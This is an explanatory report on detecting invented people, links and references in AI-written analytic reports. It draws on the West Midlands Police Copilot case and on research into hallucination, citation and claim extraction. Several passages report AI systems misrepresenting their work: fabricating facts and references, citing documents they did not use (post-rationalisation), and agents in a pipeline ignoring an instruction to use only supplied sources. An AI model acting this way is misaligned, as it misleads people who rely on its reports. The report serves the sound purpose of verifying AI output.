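# Checking AI-generated analysis against its sources: how to find invented people, organisations, references and relationships

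## What AI systems invent in analytic reports, and what it means to check them

Checking AI-generated analysis against its sources means finding out whether the source documents support each statement in a report that an AI system wrote, in whole or in part. Analytic reports describe events and connections, such as who owns a company, who paid a contractor or which official signed, and cite the documents that show them. AI systems get much of this right but invent some of it. A system may name a firm that does not exist or describe a payment that nobody made. Researchers usually call such output "hallucination". It reads as fluently as the accurate statements around it, so a reader has to check the documents to find it.

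In this report, a claim is a single statement that a reader can judge as supported or unsupported without reading the rest of the report. A source record is the document, database row or message that should support a claim. An entity is a named person, organisation, place, event or document, and a link is a stated relationship between two entities, such as "owns" or "paid". A fabrication is an entity, link, quotation or source that the AI system reports but no record supports. The term does not imply intent.

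### The football match that never took place

In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham, was planning for a Europa League match on 6 November between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 16 October the city's Safety Advisory Group, through which the council, the police and other bodies advise on event safety, followed a police recommendation and told Aston Villa not to give tickets to the visiting fans. After heavy public criticism, the group arranged to review the matter on 24 October, and its chair asked the police to put their information in writing. The document the police sent listed Maccabi's most recent UK match as one against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match existed.

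Sir Andy Cooke, then the Chief Inspector of Constabulary, reviewed about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people. His letter to the Home Secretary of 14 January, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), lists the match first among eight inaccuracies in the police document. One interviewee told him that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

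The force had by then denied this twice. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) gives the dates in its report as the group of MPs who oversee the Home Office. On 1 December 2025 the Chief Constable, Craig Guildford, told the committee that the reference came from "social media scraping" and not from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he told the committee that the force did not use AI and that somebody had found the match through Google. Paul Kohler, the member who had asked him both times, recalled both denials in a Commons debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *West Midlands Police Debate* (2026). On 12 January Guildford wrote to the committee that the match had come from Copilot. In a passage of the letter printed by the technology site Windows Central, he said he had learned this "on Friday afternoon", which would be 9 January, three days after the second denial.

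The committee concluded that Guildford had not misled it on purpose, because nobody had told him before he gave evidence. Others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee saw evidence that whoever used Copilot was not authorised to. Guildford has since retired. On 26 August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating his conduct and that of three officers and a staff member. The Jewish Chronicle's *Former West Midlands Police chief investigated for ‘gross misconduct’* reports that the staff member is alleged to have used AI to source the inaccurate information. The IOPC had not reached a finding on that allegation.

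The AI-invented match cannot have caused the ban on the fans, because it entered a document that the police submitted a week after the decision of 16 October, to defend the ban. Windows Central therefore had the order wrong when it reported that the error led the police to rate the match high-risk and that the ban followed. However, the group's chair meant to rely on the document for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", so the invented match was in front of people who could still have changed their minds. The Home Affairs Committee also found that a police letter of 10 October, six days before the decision, already contained questionable claims about disorder in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played Ajax in November 2024, and that some of these came from an AI search. Cooke noted that the police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October, but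 that the commanders would have had them in mind. He attributed the slant of the police evidence to confirmation bias, saying that the officers expected trouble from these fans and gave too much weight to whatever fitted that expectation. If he is right, Copilot supplied material for a view that the force already held.

Nobody checked a fixture list, which would have shown that the match was invented. Cooke found that some of the material in the document had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the document. The inspectorate's final report came out in September 2026. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), it recommended that chief constables put quality checks around any intelligence product made with AI, and that members of safety advisory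 groups declare their use of AI tools and have a person verify the output. Neither recommendation explains how to verify it.

### Why language models guess

Copilot and similar products run on language models. Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It learned these probabilities from an enormous body of writing, and further training adjusted them so that its answers satisfy users and do well on tests. The model does not look up facts during this process. With retrieval, the system first fetches documents or web pages and adds them to the model's input, but the model can still write something that they do not contain. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, so it can search, open files, run programs and choose its next step based on the results. If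 it invents a detail at one step, it may base the next step on that detail.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that both stages of training lead a model to keep writing when it lacks a fact.

During the first stage the model learns to reproduce the patterns of its training text. Spelling has a pattern, and models rarely misspell. Birthdays have none: knowing a thousand of them does not help with the next. Kalai and colleagues make this exact by comparing two tasks, writing a statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can serve as a judge, since one can ask whether it gives a statement more than a certain probability. Let the judge face a pile that is half valid statements and half random errors. Then, for a model trained on error-free text,

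error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ.

The fraction is tiny when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong answers. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the actual frequencies, and the paper argues that ordinary first-stage training keeps it small. That leaves the judging error. Where nothing in the training text separates the right date from the wrong ones, the judge does little better than chance, and the model must often write falsehoods. As a rule of thumb for such arbitrary facts, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This applies to the raw model after the first stage of training and is not an error rate for a finished product.

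The second stage is meant to reduce such errors, but most tests of language models reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of a date can expect a tenth of a point from guessing and zero from admitting ignorance. However low its confidence, it never scores better on average by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a student bluffing in an exam. They looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. On this account, developers who tune their models to score well on these benchmarks are teaching them to guess.

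The remedy that the paper proposes is to announce a confidence threshold *t* with each question and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 0.9 a wrong answer costs nine points, and guessing pays only for a model that is more than 90% sure. (The paper also prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, where its own formula gives 3. People's reports need checking too.)

In one of the paper's small tests, an open model was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. In another, three well-known systems were asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation. They gave three plausible titles from three different years, and none had the right title or year. These tests date from May 2025, and the systems in the dissertation test had no web search, so the results illustrate the mechanism but don't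 show how often a current system errs.

Other explanations mostly add to this one. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that the people whose ratings developers use in the second stage often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so the model learns to sound confident. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and others that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues object to calling hallucination "inevitable", because a program that holds a fixed list of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. They are right, but such a program could not answer most of the questions an analytic report has to cover, so the dispute changes little for someone checking a report.

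For anyone checking a report, it matters which facts the system is likely to guess. The theory predicts trouble with facts that follow no pattern and appear in few places, such as a director's year of birth, the size of a shareholding or the date of a minor fixture. Analytic reports consist largely of such facts. A precise detail is not necessarily reliable, because guesses tend to be specific, giving a full date where an honest answer would be "some time in autumn". The match against West Ham, for example, came with a day, a month, a year and the stage of the competition.

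### Five kinds of error

The West Midlands document is a useful example because Cooke compared its claims one by one with information from the Dutch police and official Dutch reports. The Home Affairs Committee attributed some of the false claims about Amsterdam to Copilot without specifying which, so officers may have made some of the errors below. The kinds of error, and the work of finding them, are the same in either case.

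The simplest kind of invention is a person, organisation, place, event or document that does not exist. The match against West Ham is an example. It was believable partly because both clubs are real.

Two real entities can also merge into one. This happens most often with people who share a name. Deciding whether two mentions of a name refer to the same person or thing is called entity resolution. Events can merge as well. According to the police document, 5,000 officers were deployed in Amsterdam. The Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 to the British force as the figure for an Israeli national team match in Paris. Cooke found nothing to substantiate the larger number for Amsterdam, and Guildford later described it to MPs as a "professional assumption". It looks very much as if the Paris figure was mistakenly attributed to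 Amsterdam.

An invented link joins real entities through a relationship that no record supports. According to the police document, a crowd of 500 to 600 Maccabi fans had thrown innocent members of the public into the river. The Dutch police knew of one person who had ended up in a canal, a Maccabi supporter thrown in by people who apparently belonged to a pro-Palestinian group. The document reversed the roles of attacker and victim, an error that checking whether every name exists would not catch.

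An AI system may also cite a document that nobody wrote, as with the three dissertation titles. Fabricated references like these have appeared in official reports. In other cases, it may cite a real document that does not contain the statement attributed to it. A hurried reader is more likely to miss this second error, because a search for the title finds the document.

The last kind of error is a conclusion stronger than its evidence, which can occur even when every entity and link is sound. The police document described "several" injured Dutch officers, but the Dutch police knew of only one, who had suffered hearing loss. It also described serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers, whereas one of the official reports contained a single report of an assault on one driver. Both claims had some basis, but together they gave the Safety Advisory Group a picture of the disorder, and of the Maccabi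 fans' part in it, that Cooke judged to be exaggerated.

### Support and truth

A claim is supported when a careful reader of the source record would accept all of it without adding assumptions. Support depends on the record, while truth depends on the world, so a supported claim can be false and an unsupported one can be true.

The number of Dutch officers shows how a supported claim can be false. The police letter of 10 October gave the number as 2,000, which matched the force's own notes of what the Dutch commanders had told it. A reader checking only whether the notes supported the figure would have been right to accept it. But the same commanders gave the inspectors a figure of 1,200. Nobody can now settle whether they misspoke, were misheard or counted differently, because no recording of the video meeting exists and the British officer who attended threw away his handwritten notes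 after turning them into an email.

It is just as common for a true statement to lack support. Anyone who wrote in mid-December 2025 that AI had invented the West Ham match would have been right, but no public record supported the claim, and the Chief Constable's evidence to Parliament suggested otherwise. Someone checking the claim against sources would have had to mark it unsupported.

Kalai and colleagues mention a related distinction, common in research on hallucination, between intrinsic errors, which contradict the material in the user's request, and extrinsic errors, which contradict the training data or the outside world. The two distinctions differ slightly because a claim can lack support without contradicting anything. For example, a report may add a payment that does not appear in the records.

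Checking a claim against its sources first tests whether they support it. Someone with the claim and the record can settle that and show a colleague how, whereas establishing whether the claim is true may require records that nobody has. Checking support is still important, as the West Ham match shows. It failed that check before anyone needed to ask whether it had taken place, because the only record of it was the output of the system that had made it up.

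### Three error rates

With long reports, people hand part of this work to a checker, a program that tests whether a record supports a claim. The checker is often a language model itself, and it makes mistakes. A claim is called bad here if the records do not support it and good if they do. Recall is the share of bad claims that the checker flags. The false alarm rate is the share of good claims that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are bad.

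Suppose a report contains 1,000 claims, 100 of them bad, and the checker flags 80 of the bad claims and 90 of the 900 good ones. Its recall is 80% and its false alarm rate is 10%. Of its 170 flags, 80 are correct, so its precision is 47%. On a better report, with only 20 bad claims in 1,000, the same checker with the same recall and false alarm rate flags 16 bad claims and 98 good ones, so its precision drops to 14%. A person who works through these flags will find that about six out of seven are false alarms, and may well stop taking them seriously.

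One rate is therefore of little use on its own. A program can reach 100% recall by flagging every claim, or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing. Precision depends on the report as much as on the checker, so a figure measured on error-ridden test material will overstate the checker's precision on careful work. The same three rates apply to human checkers, who also miss errors and raise false alarms.

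### The Norwell memo

Real cases are untidy, and the full set of records is seldom open to the public. The following small case is invented, with all its people and companies, so that every record that matters can be on view. An AI system has received 120 records about a haulage firm, Norwell Freight, and its dealings with a city government. From them it has written a memo of four sentences:

> Dana Reyes controls Norwell Freight through Calder Holdings. Reyes, of the city procurement office, approved three Norwell contracts in 2023. Norwell paid Calder through Orrin Consulting. This is a conflict of interest.

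These are the records that bear on it, under the numbers they carry in the file:

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| R14 | Calder owns 60% of Norwell. |
| R22 | Calder's director is D. Reyes, born 1961. |
| R37 | Dana Reyes, born 1984, works in city procurement. |
| R38 and R39 | Dana Reyes of city procurement signed two Norwell contracts in 2023. |
| R51 | Norwell paid Calder directly. |

The name Orrin Consulting appears in none of the 120 records.

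The table shows the relevant records side by side, but a real checker does not see them that way. In the file, R22 and R37 are fifteen places apart, among records on other matters. The memo gives no record numbers, so a reader who has only its four sentences cannot tell which of the 120 records any of them is based on.

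## Setting up the work so that every statement points to a record

Checking an AI-written report goes much faster if each statement names the record it rests on, and it is best to arrange this before the system starts writing. Without these pointers, anyone who doubts a sentence in the invented Norwell memo may have to read the whole file, and can then say only that they found no support for it. Adding pointers later means either doing that search by hand or asking a program to find sources for existing text, which creates another problem.

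### What to arrange before the system writes

Every record, and every passage in it, needs an identifier that never changes. For example, R37 could identify a record and R37.2 its second paragraph. Titles and list positions are poor substitutes, because two invoices may share a title and positions shift when somebody adds a document. If someone corrects a record, the new version should get its own identifier and the old one should stay in the file. Paragraphs are usually the right size for a passage. A pointer to a whole contract leaves the reader to search forty pages, while a pointer to a single sentence may leave out a condition in the sentence before it.

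Each statement must have a pointer to a record, and a program can enforce this by rejecting any sentence that lacks one. A statement that includes a count needs one pointer for each item, so a memo that mentions three contracts should point to each of them.

Reports also mix what the records contain with what the system concludes from them, so each statement needs a label, "from the record" or "inference". *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) describes an experimental system for intelligence analysis that keeps the two separate. It stores each item taken from a field report with that report's identity. It stores the hypotheses that the model makes by combining items separately, with links to whatever they combine. On one training exercise, the system turned 41 reports into 41 items of evidence and four hypotheses.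 The models of the time reasoned superficially about them, but the storage scheme does not depend on the model's reasoning ability. In the Norwell memo, "This is a conflict of interest" is an inference and should point to the claims it builds on.

Finally, the system must be allowed to report that it found no record. Kalai and colleagues argued that models learn to guess when "I don't know" earns no credit, and a source field that can't be left empty probably has the same effect on citations. Models do use the option when they have it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, told four small models to answer only from numbered passages and to reply "I don't know" if the answer wasn't there. The models declined to answer 15% to 52% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. The experiment did not measure how often they were right to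 decline.

### The claim ledger

A claim ledger is a table with one row for each claim. The right-hand column below shows one row from the ledger for the Norwell memo, written vertically.

| Field | What it holds | Norwell entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim number | A number that never changes | C2 |
| Place | Where the claim stands in the report | Sentence 2 |
| Claim | The statement, worded to stand alone | Dana Reyes of the city procurement office approved three Norwell Freight contracts in 2023 |
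| Pointers | Identifiers of the passages | R38.1, R39.1 |
| Record content | Text that a program copies from those passages | Dana Reyes of city procurement signed a Norwell contract in 2023 (one contract in each record) |
| Basis | From the record, or inference | From the record |
| Gaps | Parts of the claim without a record | Third contract: no record found |
| Origin | System, version and time of writing | First drafting run |
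| Verdict | Whether the record supports the claim, and who judged it | Empty |

This ledger would have exposed the problem with the third contract during the writing. The system must give one pointer per contract, but it has only two. It can then write "two", report that the third pointer is missing, or make up an identifier, which a program can catch.

A program should also fill in the record content, because a model that retypes a passage may change it. The verdict stays empty at this stage because a pointer only gives the reader a place to look. Judging whether the passage supports the claim is a separate step, and the system that wrote the claim should not do it.

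### Four ways of attaching a source

Letting the model write references from memory is the weakest method, because it doesn't even guarantee that the source exists. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared older and newer models on research-level mathematics, using 90 answers from each of eight models. The newer models produced 5.6 times as many reference-like mentions per answer and 5.0 times as many fakes. The proportion of fakes therefore fell by only about a tenth, and readers have far more of them to catch in each answer. Some of the newer models are surely better at mathematics than the older ones, but that evidently did not stop them from inventing references.

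A model can instead cite while it writes. The system supplies the records with their identifiers, and the model puts an identifier after each statement. A program then checks every identifier against the list of supplied records and removes any that match nothing. For example, if the model attaches R207 to a sentence in the Norwell memo but the file ends at R120, the program removes R207. Every remaining identifier points to a real record, so no citation to an invented passage gets through.

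But the program doesn't check the pointer against the statement, so it would accept any of the 120 identifiers for any sentence. If the model attaches R51 to "Norwell paid Calder through Orrin Consulting", the pointer passes because R51 exists. It also looks plausible, because R51 describes a payment from Norwell to Calder, but the payment it describes is direct and the record doesn't mention Orrin. The filter therefore removes pointers to records that don't exist, but not pointers to real records that fail to support the statement.

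A stricter method is to select quotations first and write from them. The model picks passages, a program copies them word for word, and the model writes its sentences around the copies. The software developer Simon Willison describes a version of this that Matt Yeung named "deterministic quoting". This guarantees that the quoted words occur in the source, but in the sentences between quotations the model can still overstate the passage or add something from elsewhere. The selection can also mislead by leaving out a paragraph that retracts the quoted claim.

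The remaining method adds citations after the text is finished, using a program that searches the records for passages matching each sentence. The sources are real if the program chooses only from those records, and few sentences are left without a source. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with citing during writing, mostly on one model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). On FEVER, a collection of factual claims to verify, citing during writing scored 94% for correctness but covered only 27% of the right sources. Adding citations afterwards scored 75% for correctness and covered 74% of the right sources. The two methods scored nearly the same on a scientific collection.

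Two library staff also read samples of the answers and found citations that were fabricated or pointed outside the reference collection. These appeared in 41% of answers with citations written during generation and 37% of answers with citations added afterwards. Both averages include runs in which the model had no retrieved documents, so I would expect lower rates from a system with an identifier filter. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards for high-stakes work, because it covers more.

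For analytic reports that advice seems doubtful. Coverage goes up partly because the program looks for something that agrees with a sentence nobody intends to change. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such citations unfaithful by design, since the source played no part in producing the sentence. (RAG is short for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for writing with retrieval.)

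### A citation function in practice

Some providers now build citation into their products. Anthropic's documentation page *Citations* describes how this works for its Claude models. A developer sends the documents with the question and turns citations on for all of them or none. The software splits plain text and PDF files into sentences. Developers who have already divided their material into passages can send each one as a separate block, which the software leaves as it is. This suits a file with passage identifiers.

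The answer is returned in pieces, each of which may have a list of citations. Each citation gives the cited text, the document's title and number, and a range of characters, pages or blocks, depending on the type of document. Claude writes only a compact pointer, which the software uses to look up the text, so the wording comes from the document. An earlier copy of the documentation, from May 2026, stated that citations "are guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents", and a worked example from Anthropic likewise rules out citations to documents or locations that the developer did not supply.

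This gives the same guarantee as the identifier filter and also ensures that quotations are exact, but it does not ensure that every statement has a citation. Anthropic advises developers who extract data field by field to check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the function guarantees neither. A prompt that asks only for JSON, a common data format, may produce few or no citations.

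The numbering can cause smaller errors when these citations are moved into a ledger. Documents are numbered from zero, so if the 120 Norwell records are supplied in order, R14 is document 13. Pages are numbered from one, and the range ends on the page after the last one cited, so a quotation on page 5 has the range 5 to 6. The document number is also only a position in that request. The simplest remedy is to put the record identifier in the title field, which is returned with each citation.

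Scans are a more serious problem because the function cannot cite images or scanned PDFs without extractable text. If Norwell's third contract existed only as a scan, the system could report "no record found" even though the contract was in the file. A list of records the system could not read therefore belongs next to the ledger.

### Citations that fit an answer the model already had

A model may also answer from its training and then cite a supplied document that fits. Wallat and colleagues named this post-rationalisation. They define a citation as faithful if the document was among those supplied, supports the statement, and causally influenced it. If a model answers from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a page that confirms it, the citation meets only the first two conditions, yet it looks identical to a faithful one.

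Their test used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. It answered real users' questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a few words from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of a different document and asked again. A model that cites what it used should ignore the added words. When the words were added to a random document, Command R+ cited that document in 12% of the cases in which the old statement reappeared (116 of 936). The share was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

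These figures, from December 2024, came from a test without a control. Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and added a control that used the same documents without the pasted words. In one example, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After they pasted four words of that answer into the summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead, even though the Ledger article was still among the documents.

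The control matters most for documents that the answer already cites elsewhere. When the researchers counted any citation to such a document, the figure was 100% without the pasted words, because the test had picked documents that the answer cited. The 79% to 90% they got with the pasted words is therefore not evidence that those words caused the citations. The same effect may account for some of the 55% for Command R+.

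For relevant documents that had no citation, the pasted words led the model to cite the document for that claim in 14.0% and 14.8% of cases on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set of web pages. The control rate for these documents is zero. The paper's summary of "one in seven" on Wikipedia questions is therefore a little high for the third set. Three other models, which their developers had trained with reinforcement learning to search and answer correctly, did no better than the model they started from.

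Some of this may not be post-rationalisation. Once someone has pasted the words into a passage, a model that cites it might just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan raise this possibility but did not check cases by hand to see how often it applies.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether a model's answers came from the passages it was given or from memory. They took a number, typically a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it in the passages with a false one and asked again. A model that now gave the false number had used the passages, and one that kept the original had answered from memory. Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory, and within the Qwen2.5 family the share was highest in the largest model. In the four models that cited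 regularly, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still carried a citation, a rate similar to that of the other answers.

The rate depends on the size of the change. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 4.6% when the researchers moved the year by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century. The lower figure is probably closer to ordinary use, because real documents are rarely absurd. All six models are small, and nobody can run the full test on the leading commercial models because they don't expose the probabilities that part of it needs.

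Abbas and colleagues also ran a standard automatic checker on the answers. It did no better than chance at telling which answers came from memory and which from the passages, and they conclude that support checks inherently cannot detect the difference. This is right in ordinary use, since a passage that agrees with the claim should pass. But their experiment does not quite show it, because the checker was also weak. For the 35 memory answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, none of the cited passages contained the year in the answer, which a careful reader could have noticed.

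More encouragingly, in about a quarter of its cases the largest Qwen model gave the year from the passage, added the year from memory and included a warning that the source looked wrong. A ledger can list the year from the passage, marked "from the record", with the warning as a note beside it.

A model can cite a document that it did not use. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) investigated how Llama-3.1-8B decides to cite. They ran the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which of them changed the decision. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", much depended on whether the document also contained the name Uganda, while the model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. The model may therefore decide whether to cite in parallel with producing the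 answer, largely by matching names. In the Norwell file, R22 and R37 both contain the name Reyes, so a model that cites by name could attach either record to a sentence about Dana Reyes, despite the different birth years.

How much post-rationalisation matters depends on what the citation is used for. A bank record of a payment confirms the payment however the model came to mention it, so Abbas and colleagues go too far in holding that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce. But when a model answers from memory and then looks for a record that agrees, nothing prompts it to report one that disagrees. Its memory may also be out of date, so that it names last year's director of a real company. Most importantly, a page full of correct citations does not show that the system worked from the file.

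### Six agents and one question

The same thing can happen in a chain of agents. Robin Dimyanoglu, who writes about cyber threat intelligence, built a pipeline of six AI agents as a weekend project to speed up structured analytical techniques, the methods analysts use to keep their biases in check. These techniques take a trained group a very long time to do properly. His post, *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?* (Dimyanoglu, 2026), answers its title question with "Apparently Not". The agents had instructions to use the sources the pipeline had collected, but they filled gaps in those sources from their training knowledge.

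This was one informal test on one query, so it shows that agents can ignore such an instruction, but not how often they do. A prompt can't enforce an instruction, and when an agent in a chain fills a gap, the next agent receives the result as ordinary text. If each agent had to hand over ledger rows along with its prose, the next agent could still see the gap, unless an earlier one had covered it with a post-rationalised citation.

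### Two standards for recording origin

The format for such records can build on PROV, a general model for describing where something came from. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published it in 2013. PROV has three basic parts. An entity is any item with an origin worth recording, such as a file or a draft, so the word covers more than named people and organisations. An activity is something that takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened.

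In PROV's terms, the Norwell memo is an entity, and the activity that generated it is a drafting run that used the 120 records. The AI system is the agent associated with the run, acting on behalf of the analyst who started it. Anyone who later follows a trace needs this chain. But PROV alone wouldn't show the memo's reader which records support a particular claim, because the log would list all 120. To show that, each claim has to be treated as its own entity, derived from particular passages. A derivation supplied by the model deserves no more trust than the model's citations. The software around the model should log whatever it can observe directly, such as which records it sent and when.

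The other standard comes from American intelligence agencies and covers what readers need to be told. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, sets it out in Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, which replaced a 2007 directive of the same name. According to Pangea Research's *Show Your Work*, the current directive applies to the products that each agency designates in consultation with ODNI, so it doesn't cover every working note.

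ODNI's *ICD 203* requires analysts to identify the sources behind their judgements and to describe, as Directive 206 sets out, whatever affects the quality and credibility of those sources. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) asks for enough information for readers to find and retrieve the sources, but warns against exhaustive lists. A supplementary standard, ICS 206-01, covers open sources. According to Pangea Research, it addresses how to cite social media posts and document an analyst's use of AI tools. A rule like that would have required the West Midlands document to name Copilot where it mentioned the match against West Ham.

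PROV has no built-in measure of source quality, but the American rules require a description of it. The ledger can include a field for a short source description, covering who made the record, how they were in a position to know, and whether an AI tool helped make it.

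## Splitting a report into claims that can be checked

Programs can easily split a report into sentences, but a ledger with one row per claim needs a finer split, because one sentence often makes several claims, and some may be supported when others are not. For example, the second sentence of the Norwell memo gives Dana Reyes's job and lists three contracts. Her job and two of the contracts are on record, but the third contract is not. Marking the whole sentence "supported" would hide the fact that one contract is not on record, and marking it "unsupported" would cast doubt on her job as well.

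When automatic checkers misjudge a sentence that makes several claims, they tend to mark it as supported. *CREDENCE* (2026), which describes a system for splitting claims, explains that strong evidence for two of three parts can outweigh evidence against the third. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also found that the model accepted statements with several parts when it had evidence for only some of them.

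### How Claimify extracts claims

Claim extraction turns a text into a list of statements that someone can check one at a time. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft Research method that does this with a language model. Claimify is designed for long AI-generated answers to users' questions, but its steps also suit an analytic report. A program first splits the text into sentences and gives each one some context, such as the surrounding sentences and the headings above it.

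The model then keeps sentences that can be fully checked, drops those with nothing checkable, and rewrites the rest without their uncheckable parts. For example, it should remove only "iconic" from "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes".

Next the model checks for ambiguity. A word may have an unclear reference, as in "They will update the policy next year". The grammar may also allow two readings. For example, a sentence saying that AI "has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean both advances at both companies, or one at each. The model resolves the ambiguity if a group of readers, given the context, would probably agree on one reading. Otherwise it sets the whole sentence aside, including any clear parts. Someone checking a report should read these sentences, because an unclear statement is a fault in the report.

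Finally, the model splits the sentence into separate claims and adds the context each one needs to be understood alone (decontextualisation). Claimify puts square brackets around anything the sentence only implied. In an answer about celebrities' views on the Middle East, "John has called for peace" may become "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". A checker can then see which words the model inferred from context and so could be wrong.

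### How well extraction works

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, the assistant that generated the fictitious West Ham match. They compared it with three earlier methods called VeriScore, SAFE and DnD. All four methods ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Method | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details captured | Claims not harmed by missing context |
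|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 78.4% |

The 99% measures entailment, which means that an extracted claim must be true if its source text is true. The source text here is the AI's answer with the user's question, so the figure shows how faithfully Claimify restates an answer, not whether any document supports it. An extractor that took the West Ham match from the police document would have counted as successful. GPT-4o also did the grading, and it disagreed with the researchers on five of the 80 claims they graded themselves, so 99.0% and 99.2% are in effect the same score.

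Extracted claims still need to follow from the report, because a checker would otherwise blame the report for something the extractor made up. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) recommends comparing every extracted claim with the original and deleting any that the original does not support.

Coverage is the weaker point. Claimify missed about one checkable detail in eight, and VeriScore, which had the same entailment score, missed almost half. Both may have missed more, because the researchers counted details only in the 81% of sentences where the model and the human annotators agreed on whether there was anything to check. An unsupported claim that the extractor drops never reaches a checker. One safeguard is to mark the words in the report that each claim came from, then read the unmarked text.

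The last column concerns decontextualisation. Suppose John Smith says on a podcast about electric vehicles that he supports government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a checker may reject it after finding that he opposes regulations in healthcare. Metropolitansky and Larson had a model write a second version of each claim with all the available context. They then searched Google separately for evidence on each version and compared the verdicts. Claimify's version and the fuller one received different verdicts in 11.5% of cases. In another 7.9%, both versions passed, but the evidence for the shorter one did not support the fuller one. In their example, the claim "Miller has been described as an architect" comes from a sentence about the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A search could support the claim with a page about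 a different Miller, who designs buildings.

These results come from one collection of answers and one model. A much smaller manual check suggests that a good extractor's mistakes are mostly minor. *VetScore* (2026) reports problems in 11 of 120 splits of AI answers to veterinary questions. Five of the 11 slightly changed the meaning, and none of the 120 added or omitted a fact.

### How large a claim should be

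Splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which contains two claims but could be split further, into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Each split makes it easier to find the part that fails the check, but it may also remove a condition that the claim needs in order to be true.

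*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates this with a sentence that gives France 64.5 million inhabitants in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. Without the exclusion, the number is wrong. But if the sentence is checked as a whole, one wrong year makes all of it count as false. *TriQua* therefore stores a core statement, "France has a population of 64.5 million", and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. The checker sees the complete claim but can mark a single qualifier as the error. On 157 AI-written biographies, the resulting scores were on average slightly closer to human ratings than those of two other methods, whichever of five models was used.

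The same approach works in a ledger. Two statements need separate rows if they could rest on different records or if one could be wrong without the other. Dates, amounts and conditions should stay with the statement they limit. Using a fixed template for every claim works less well than judging each one this way. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) found that forcing short claims into slots for who, what, when, where, why and how lowered accuracy, while splitting that adapted to the claim lowered it much less.

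### Whether splitting makes checking more accurate

Hu, Long and Wang (2025) found in *Decomposition Dilemmas* that splitting a text can make the final verdict less accurate. They had a model split each text, searched for evidence on each part, scored the parts with a checker and combined the scores into one verdict on the text. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%.

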